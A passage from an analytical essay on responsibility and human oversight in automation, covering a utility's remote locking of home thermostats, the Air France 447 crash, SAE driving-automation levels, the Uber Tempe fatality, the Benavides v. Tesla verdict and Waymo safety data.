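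The trial doesn't directly contradict the Bonneville pilot. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues' *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reported that the data ruled out savings above 4.3 per cent for electricity and 2.9 per cent for gas. The prediction for gas was therefore wrong, but an electricity saving of 1.3 per cent, or even 4 per cent, remained possible. The trial also used a Honeywell thermostat, not a Nest. The Honeywell learned how fast the house warmed up, but people programmed their own schedules, so the trial can't show whether a program that infers people's wishes saves energy.

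Brandon and colleagues compare people who override their thermostats to patients who don't take their medicine. That makes sense for a government that subsidises thermostats to save energy. But for someone who gets home cold and turns up the heat, the override is a valuable feature. The 1.7 overrides a day can therefore count both as a failure of the energy policy and as a sign that people still controlled their homes.

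Overrides aren't always so frequent. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied owners of Ecobee thermostats in Ontario, where electricity costs more in the afternoon. The company encouraged a randomly chosen group to turn on a feature that cools the house in advance and then lets it get between 1 and 4 degrees warmer while the price is high. Between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. the air conditioner's compressor ran for about 44 minutes less, a drop of 88 per cent. On average, homes were less than half a degree further from the temperature people preferred, and people rarely overrode the feature.

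These owners had used their thermostats for at least a year and paid the higher afternoon price themselves. They could set how aggressively the program saved money on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 effectively turned the feature off. Under those conditions, most people seem willing to let a program make them slightly warmer. The study doesn't show how they would react if the program made them much warmer, or if they couldn't refuse.

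### Whom the thermostat works for

Noessel saw that an agent might serve its maker as well as its user. In another chapter, he recalls a 2008 rumour that the shuffle function in Apple's iTunes wasn't random. David Braue of CNET tested it and found that it favoured songs from Apple's own store and from certain record labels. Noessel reports that an official denial followed and the controversy soon faded. He thinks agents are especially open to such bias, because most people can't inspect the software and it often acts while they aren't watching.

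The installers in Washington State openly chose "max savings" for other people's homes. A household that preferred a warmer bedroom could change the setting, and about a third of the thermostats were no longer on "max savings" when Nest supplied data in 2016. The dispute over whom the device serves came up in Colorado because people couldn't change such a setting, and it may never come up as long as they can.

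On 30 August 2022, temperatures around Denver climbed into the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C) and a power plant in Pueblo failed. The utility, Xcel Energy, had a programme called AC Rewards that let it adjust customers' thermostats when demand was high. That afternoon it locked about 22,000 thermostats for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's house in Arvada and found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), with a message about an "energy emergency". Other customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C).

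The programme had about 45,600 members, according to KNSI's *22000 colorado xcel energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022). Members got $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, told Denver7 that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control in return for the money and a more reliable grid. He said it was the first time in six years that customers hadn't been able to override their thermostats. Talarico said he'd had no idea this could happen.

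Both may well have been right. Boston 25 News (2022) reports that customers could opt out at any time except in rare system emergencies. Someone who joined in 2017 would have been able to override every adjustment for several summers, and would have come to expect that she always could. The exception applied on a very hot afternoon, when she was most likely to want to override the adjustment.

What people consented to depends on what Xcel told them at the start and how plainly. In August 2026, the enrolment page that Greater Grid runs for Xcel's AC Rewards promised that members "stay in complete control" and can opt out of any event at any time. That page isn't evidence of what people in Colorado read before 2022, but if the emergency exception still exists and appears only in the terms, a reasonable customer could join now without knowing about it.

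On 30 August the thermostats acted as Xcel's agents. Customers had bought them, but they followed the utility's instruction and did not accept the owners'. A human agent who obeyed someone else against an employer's wishes would normally be dismissed, but these customers had signed an agreement that allowed it in return for $25 a year.

The locked thermostats still served their owners in one way, because the customers needed the grid to keep working and would have had no air conditioning at all if it had failed. Each household had a greater interest in the others putting up with the heat than in putting up with it itself. A lock is one way to handle that kind of problem, since a few thousand overrides could have used up much of the electricity that the programme was supposed to save.

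Even so, Xcel could have made a much better offer by Noessel's standards. It could have asked customers plainly, on a separate setup screen, "In a rare emergency we may lock your thermostat for several hours. Do you agree?" It could have exempted people with medical conditions that make heat dangerous, and limited how hot everyone else's house would get. Some customers would have said no, leaving Xcel with fewer thermostats to lock, but it would have known that the customers whose thermostats it locked had agreed.

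Here are the six questions for a thermostat enrolled in the programme, on an ordinary evening and on the day of the lock.

| | An ordinary summer evening | 30 August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The household, partly through the habits the program has recorded | Xcel, which wanted to reduce demand |
| Who chooses the method? | The thermostat's program | Xcel, which limited the cooling and locked the setting |
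| Who carries it out? | The thermostat and the air conditioner | The same machines |
| Who notices trouble? | Anyone at home who feels too hot, and perhaps nobody if the house is empty | Xcel noticed the shortage of power, and the people indoors noticed the heat |
| Who can stop it in time? | Anyone with the dial or the app | Only Xcel, although people could still open a window or go somewhere cooler |
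| Who had to answer afterwards? | Usually nobody outside the household | Xcel, to its customers and to reporters |

Nobody in these reports fell ill. If an elderly man had collapsed in one of the houses at 88°F, the weather, the failed power plant and the lock would all have contributed. Xcel would have had a duty to consider customers like him before it used the lock, and it would have been to blame if it had known he was vulnerable and locked his thermostat anyway. Whether it had to pay compensation would have depended on its terms and on Colorado law. His enrolment would have helped Xcel's case, but less so if nobody had told him the override could stop working.

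## The airliner autopilot and the loss of Air France 447

A thermostat's owner can usually take over without hurry, but the pilots of Air France flight 447 had less than a minute. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, over the Atlantic at night, when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand while working out what had gone wrong. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Both pilots at the controls were awake, licensed and experienced, and each had a colleague to help, which is more than a driver supervising an automated car can count on.

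### What the pilots were supervising

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold the altitude and heading that the crew have selected. The autothrust adjusts the engines to hold the speed. The crew still choose the route and altitude, look for storms on the radar and talk to air traffic controllers. One of them, the pilot flying, is responsible for the flight path, and the other monitors it and deals with faults. Two minutes before the trouble started, the crew of flight 447 selected a heading 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid a storm, and the autopilot made the turn.

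The autopilot relies on the aircraft's speed through the air. The A330 measures this with three Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. If ice crystals block the probes, the speed readings drop and differ from each other, and the autopilot disconnects. This is reasonable, because flying on autopilot without a reliable speed could be dangerous. But the pilots' speed displays depend on the same probes, so the pilots have to take over without a reliable speed reading.

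The pilots also lose a safeguard against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and stop producing enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. When the computers can't rely on the speed readings, they switch to "alternate law", a set of rules for responding to the pilot's commands, which in this case lacked that protection.

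### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from the data and voice recorders, which lay on the ocean floor for 23 months. The captain had left to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. His colleague in the left seat was 37 and had 6,547.

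| Time (UTC) | The aircraft and its instruments | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The speed readings fail, the autopilot and autothrust disconnect, and the aircraft starts to roll right | The pilot flying takes the controls, corrects the roll and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice | His colleague asks "What is that?", perhaps about the warning |
| 2:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees | The colleague says "we've lost the speeds" and starts reading out fault messages |
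| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again, at about 50 knots less than before | The colleague has asked several times for a descent, and the pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the aircraft climbs to about 38,000 feet before it falls | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls up, while his colleague tries to call the captain |
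| 2:11:42 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops after 54 seconds | The captain returns, and the co-pilots say they have lost control |
| About 2:12:17 | The stall warning starts again | The pilot flying pushes the nose down |
| About 2:13:47 | The aircraft is near 10,000 feet | Both co-pilots move their sidesticks at once |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end, with the nose still 16 degrees up | |

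The investigators also simulated roughly the first 50 seconds without any action by the pilot flying. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed, so it needed only small corrections to keep the wings level. The procedure for unreliable speed readings is also fairly simple as written. The crew set a nose angle and engine thrust known to keep the aircraft flying safely, then find out which readings are wrong.

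### What the crew did and what the cockpit showed

The pilot flying pulled up abruptly and kept the nose too high. The BEA attributes the first movement to surprise but finds the long climb harder to explain. Both co-pilots noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the procedure for this or mentioned the stall warning and the shaking that came with it. The co-pilot in the left seat noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying to descend, which would have been enough for the moment if the pilot flying had fully complied. The left-seat co-pilot then went back to the fault messages and stopped watching the flight path closely.

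The cockpit made these mistakes easier. Several computers had detected that the measured speeds didn't agree, but the fault screen didn't show this. It listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and the pilots had to infer the cause. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The pilot flying seems to have thought so at times. After the aircraft had stalled, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the thrust to idle.

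In the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, an altitude alert sounded for 34 seconds and the stall warning for about two. After the computers lost the limit speeds, the crew had no specific visual sign of an approaching stall, and the A330 didn't display the angle of attack.

The pilots' main displays also have green crossbars, called the flight director, which show where to point the nose. These disappeared and came back several times without anyone touching a button. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they came back set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot who followed them would have raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The investigators think the bars probably influenced the pilot flying, though they can't be certain he followed them.

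The stall warning later became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and silence the warning. It therefore stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall and returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice, he reacted by pulling up, which silenced it again. This can't explain how the stall began, because the aircraft was already falling fast when the warning falsely went silent. By then, only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have recovered.

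The BEA compared seventeen similar events on other flights and found that crews rarely used the unreliable-speed procedure and often thought the stall warning made no sense. In the cases it studied in detail, pilots usually held a steady attitude or descended. On a TAM flight in 2003, both pilots pulled up too, but they pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The Air France 447 crew was therefore fairly typical in failing to diagnose the problem, but not in sustaining the climb. This matters for responsibility because the safety case for the aircraft assumed that a crew would stabilise the flight path and identify the failure quickly.

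### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, had described the general problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". She argued that designers automate as much as possible because they regard people as unreliable, yet still rely on human operators for the tasks that are too difficult for the designers to automate.

Most of the work left to the operator is watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching because they can't keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. They get worse at taking over because skills fade without practice. Yet an operator normally takes over because something is wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. She also has to work out under pressure what state the process is in, which she would already know if she had been controlling it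 by hand.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators will rarely practise on a real failure. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

Flight 447 fits the last part best, because the co-pilots had missed the chance to acquire a skill, like a trainee radiologist who always sees the software's score. They hadn't exactly forgotten how to fly an A330 by hand at high altitude, since they had never trained for it. Autopilots normally do the flying at that height, and the BEA says that training didn't make up for the missing practice. Boredom wasn't the main problem, since the co-pilots had been discussing the weather and had just changed course.

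More simulator time would only partly solve this. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Both co-pilots had practised the unreliable-speed procedure in a simulator within the previous six months. But they knew the scenario, and it didn't include the burst of fault messages they met over the Atlantic, so they hadn't learned to recognise when they needed the procedure.

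### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

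Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The association doesn't prove that mind-wandering caused the poorer performance, and sixteen pilots are a small sample. But it suggests that an hour of hand-flying each month may not be enough if somebody else still does the navigating. The result fits the failed diagnosis on flight 447 better than the sharp pull on the sidestick, which was a handling mistake.

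### More automation, worse failures

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They counted a system as more automated if it took over later functions, such as choosing an action, or did more within one function. More automation clearly improved performance while it worked and, less consistently, reduced people's workload. When it failed, people performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm seemed most likely once the machine selected the action, not just analysed information.

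This finding suggests that a pilot would be better prepared for the failure of a display that shows her a storm than for the failure of a program that also chooses the route around it. A flight director belongs to the second, riskier group because it shows the pilot what to do, even though she moves the controls herself.

This trade-off is less certain in real workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported finding no such trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the experiment did not properly test for it. Professionals may cope better than laboratory participants because they know the process and work in teams. The crew of Flight 447 coped badly, but one accident can't establish how often professionals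 do.

### Feeling in control

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues tested how automation changes the feeling of causing an outcome. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings, from choosing and carrying out a manoeuvre themselves to leaving both to the system. They then estimated the time between an action and its result. People tend to judge this interval as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, an effect called intentional binding. The more the autopilot did, the longer participants judged the interval to be and the lower they rated their own control.

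But the time estimates may not measure control. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to match what people saw and felt with and without a voluntary action. The interval they perceived shrank by the same amount either way, which suggests that people may perceive any cause and its effect as close together. The participants' own ratings in Berberian's experiment don't depend on whether time estimates measure control. But those ratings were largely accurate, because people who leave a choice to an autopilot do have less control over it.

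In an emergency, a person's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. A little over 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying said, "I don't have control of the plane at all." Yet according to the BEA, the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout the flight. The pilot flying could still move them, but he no longer understood how his inputs were affecting the aircraft.

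### The reply from safety

Flying has become much safer while autopilots have taken over more of it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, estimate that about one passenger died per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, weather radar, collision warnings and training account for some of this improvement, but automation has surely helped too. An autopilot doesn't get tired on an eleven-hour flight, and it frees the crew to plan and look for storms.

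This is consistent with Bainbridge, who never claimed that automation makes accidents more common overall. Passengers can be better off with automation that prevents a thousand minor errors, even if it makes one rare emergency harder to handle. Removing the autopilot would therefore be a poor response to flight 447. Air France instead added simulator sessions on high-altitude flight without the usual protections and on approaching a stall. The BEA's many recommendations included training pilots to deal with surprise, studying a dedicated warning for unreliable speed readings and reviewing when the stall warning stops sounding.

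### Two courts and one chain of causes

The investigators had to explain the crash without apportioning blame, but French prosecutors pursued Air France and Airbus. Air France was accused of not training pilots for icing of the probes, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines urgently or ensure such training, according to the Associated Press's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

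Both companies knew about the problem with the probes before the crash. An earlier Associated Press investigation had found that Airbus had known of trouble with this type of probe since at least 2002. Air France began replacing its probes in April 2009 and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off. In the companies' favour, the probes met requirements stricter than the certification standard, and the European regulator had examined earlier incidents and decided not to make replacement compulsory.

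In April 2023 a Paris criminal court acquitted both Air France and Airbus. It found several acts of negligence but no certain link between them and the deaths. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterise an offence," the judge said, as quoted in Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*. Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed after the acquittal.

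On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026) reports that it fined each the maximum of €225,000. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court.

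The courts disagreed mainly about causation. Both found failures by the companies, but the first court was not sure that better training or warnings would have saved the aircraft. That doubt is understandable, because other crews with similar training survived similar instrument failures. The appeal court saw the pilots' mistakes as one result of the companies' failures. The earlier incidents also support this view, because they had already shown that crews were not using the procedure the companies relied on.

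The appeal court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This makes more sense as a statement about who should bear legal responsibility. It would be false as a statement about causes, because the pilot who raised the nose plainly helped to cause the stall, and Madec's own chain includes the pilots' actions. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* contrasts the ruling with a crash report that focused mainly on the pilots. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, since the investigators also listed missing training, unclear displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents among the explanations.

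The French pilots' union welcomed the verdict and said it would be unacceptable to hold the crew solely responsible. Blaming only the crew would have made the pilots what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly controlled. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died on the flight, wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time. But the case was against the companies, and convicting a company doesn't settle which of its employees, if any, deserve moral blame.

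### The six questions at 35,000 feet

Air France set the aim of reaching Paris safely, and the crew shared it. The crew chose the route and altitude, while the autopilot chose and made the small corrections needed to maintain them. When the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, the pilot flying had to choose and make those corrections.

The computers detected the conflicting speeds first, and the pilot in the left seat noticed the climb, but no one recognised the stall. Either co-pilot could have stopped it in the first minute by lowering the nose. The captain had the authority to overrule them both, but he returned to the cockpit after the fall began and had not seen how it started. Airbus and Air France could have acted much earlier by fitting different probes, making the displays clearer or improving training. The three pilots died in the crash. The two companies had to defend themselves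 in court, and the case was still open 17 years later.

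## Cars from driver assistance to no driver

A person supervising a car in a city may have only a few seconds to prevent a crash, far less time than the crew of flight 447 had. A carmaker can respond by keeping the driver's attention on the road or by building a car that doesn't need a driver to supervise it.

### Who has to watch the road

The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its six levels are easiest to tell apart by who has to watch the road.

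| Level | What the feature does | Who has to watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or helps for a moment | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions and may ask the person to take over | The system, while the person stays ready for its request |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions and never needs the person to rescue it | The system |
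| 5 | Drives under all conditions | The system |

At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver's duty stays the same. SAE International (2021) tells drivers at both levels, "You must constantly supervise these support features". At level 3 the driver has to drive only when the feature prompts her to, so she may look away from the road until then.

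A level 2 feature can fail without detecting the failure, so the driver has to notice the danger first. A level 3 system has to detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the driver in time. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that this handover isn't immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. The driver therefore can't go to sleep, and when the alert comes, she has to take over a situation she hasn't been following, which is the problem Bainbridge described. A level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds.

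*Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, gives this rule for the lower levels: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". It also points out that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles. The same car may have a level 2 feature for the motorway and only warnings in town.

As with the ten-step scale, a high level doesn't mean the feature works well. A level 4 system is meant to drive without human supervision, but somebody has to supervise it while it is unfinished. Uber gave its test drivers that job.

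### What the software detected in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

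| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, changing several times | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No response |
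| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The software registered an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | An alarm sounded, and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore couldn't determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

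Uber's software did not account for pedestrians who step into the road, although the company knew about this hazard. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

### The brakes that stayed off

The car had two braking functions and they failed to help for different reasons, though accounts of the crash often mention that the emergency braking was off.

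The first was part of Uber's own system. The company's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. So when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, although harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

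The second function, built into the Volvo, could warn the driver of a collision and brake for pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research centre got a similar outcome on a test track, where an ordinary Volvo of the same model either avoided hitting a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

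Each of these decisions had a reason. A car that brakes violently for a plastic bag, for example, can cause an accident. But together the decisions left Vasquez as almost the only protection against a mistake by the software. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies, kept Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay, so the technical conflict had been solvable.

### One operator and her phone

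Uber required Vasquez to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The camera facing her showed that she looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and raised her eyes about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

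Accounts differ on what she was looking at. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records didn't support this. Her lawyers later said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). She wasn't watching the road in any account. The safety board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

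Vasquez failed at a task she could have performed that night, but Uber had also arranged the task so that failure was likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the system behaved. Uber then combined the jobs, which let it run more cars. This removed a second person who could watch the road and who would probably have objected to the television show.

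Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The safety board cites research showing that people get worse at detecting a machine's failures when the failures are rare. A long run of uneventful trips may therefore have made Vasquez less likely to notice a failure on the next one.

Uber had cameras in its cars that could have shown how its operators were coping, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The company dismissed half of them and retrained the others. Eighteen cases from infrequent checks should have suggested that the problem lay partly in the job. But Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations was acting as safety manager without experience in that work.

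The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The SAE levels are little help in describing Vasquez's role. She had to watch constantly and intervene without being asked, like a driver at level 2, but the board said that the system was intended to reach level 4, and the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the car as level 3.

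### Who faced charges

The safety board's findings don't decide legal fault. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on charges to a prosecutor from another county. That prosecutor, Polk (2019), concluded in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no detailed reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing in Arizona.

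Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that by sending her out without a second employee, Uber had made it certain that something would happen eventually.

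These arguments are compatible. Vasquez had a clear duty and could have fulfilled it, so blaming her isn't unfair. Uber had a duty too, and it could have prevented the death in several ways before the car left the garage. But a criminal case requires proof that a particular defendant committed a particular offence, which is often easier to establish against the person in the seat than against a company in which many people made small decisions. Civil courts can divide the fault between the driver and the company.

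### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its level 2 Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

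Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Despite its smaller share of the fault, Tesla owes about $243 million, which consists of about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the victims' side, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, which also says that Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

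Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* reports that the jury faulted Tesla, among other things, for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads that weren't highways. A driver's inattention is more dangerous on a road with intersections. Tesla could have limited where Autopilot worked, which would have protected the couple beside the road more than another warning in the manual.

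Tesla replied that McGee had accepted responsibility from the start, and pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. This is a serious argument about causation, since Autopilot can hardly be blamed for a speed the driver chose. But McGee could still have looked away because he expected the car to deal with obstacles, so the argument doesn't settle the case.

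Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. The victim, a woman standing next to a parked SUV, had not accepted the risk in the way that someone who misuses a car may seem to have done.

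Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. A manufacturers' association supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

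The manufacturers' argument is reasonable when nobody could have foreseen what the driver did. But reaching for a phone is one of the most predictable things a bored driver can do, and a system that steers for him makes it easier. As of November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### How people divide the blame

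In both crashes the person in the seat and the machine made mistakes at the same time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people judge such cases. Participants read invented stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could overrule the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

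In some stories only one of the two made a mistake. For example, the main driver was steering safely, and the backup intervened and hit the pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever driver made the mistake, whether it was a person or a machine. In other stories the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault. When a person and a machine shared the car in these stories, participants blamed the machine less.

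Awad and his colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that regulators shouldn't leave safety standards to juries. The Tempe case resembles the second kind of story, and only the human backup faced charges, though prosecutors, not a jury, made that decision. The split in *Benavides* also fits the prediction. But one verdict can't confirm the pattern, because McGee may have been more at fault, and $200 million in punitive damages is not a weak reaction. Jurors may also find it easier to blame a company that ignored a risk than to blame a car, and at a long trial they hear about the company's earlier decisions, which a short story about a driver and a car leaves out.

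### Cars with an empty driver's seat

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. They are level 4 because they drive only in certain areas and conditions and don't need the passenger to take over. If people are poor at supervising, a car might be safer without a supervisor, provided the software is good enough.

The safety evidence for Waymo's driverless cars is encouraging. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the cars' crashes with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same places. The study covered 56.7 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer reported-injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a margin of error from 87 to 99 per cent. They also had significantly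 fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the eleven types of crash studied was significantly more common than among human drivers.

Kusano and his colleagues worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data. But the crash reports came from a federal database to which companies must report, so outsiders can check much of the work. Crashes by human drivers are harder to count because police never hear about many minor ones. The researchers adjusted for these missing crashes, and the result depends somewhat on how they did it.

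The study left out freeways and covered only four cities, none of which has a snowy winter. It is also too small to compare death rates. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so average human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance Waymo's cars had covered. The human average also includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so Waymo could be much safer than average but have a smaller advantage over a sober, attentive driver. The average is still the relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to admit the taxis, because it describes the drivers the city has.

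People can still be involved in driving a car when the driver's seat is empty. According to the trade magazine Assembly, the 2021 version of SAE's standard defines two kinds of remote work, remote driving and remote assistance. A remote driver steers or brakes from a distance, while a remote assistant gives the car information or advice and leaves the driving to the software.

In 2024, Waymo described the role of its staff in helping its cars as assistance. If a car meets something ambiguous, such as a partly closed road, it can send a question to a staff member, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The software decides how to use the reply and stays in control of the car. This reverses the roles in mammography, where software advises a radiologist, who makes the decision.

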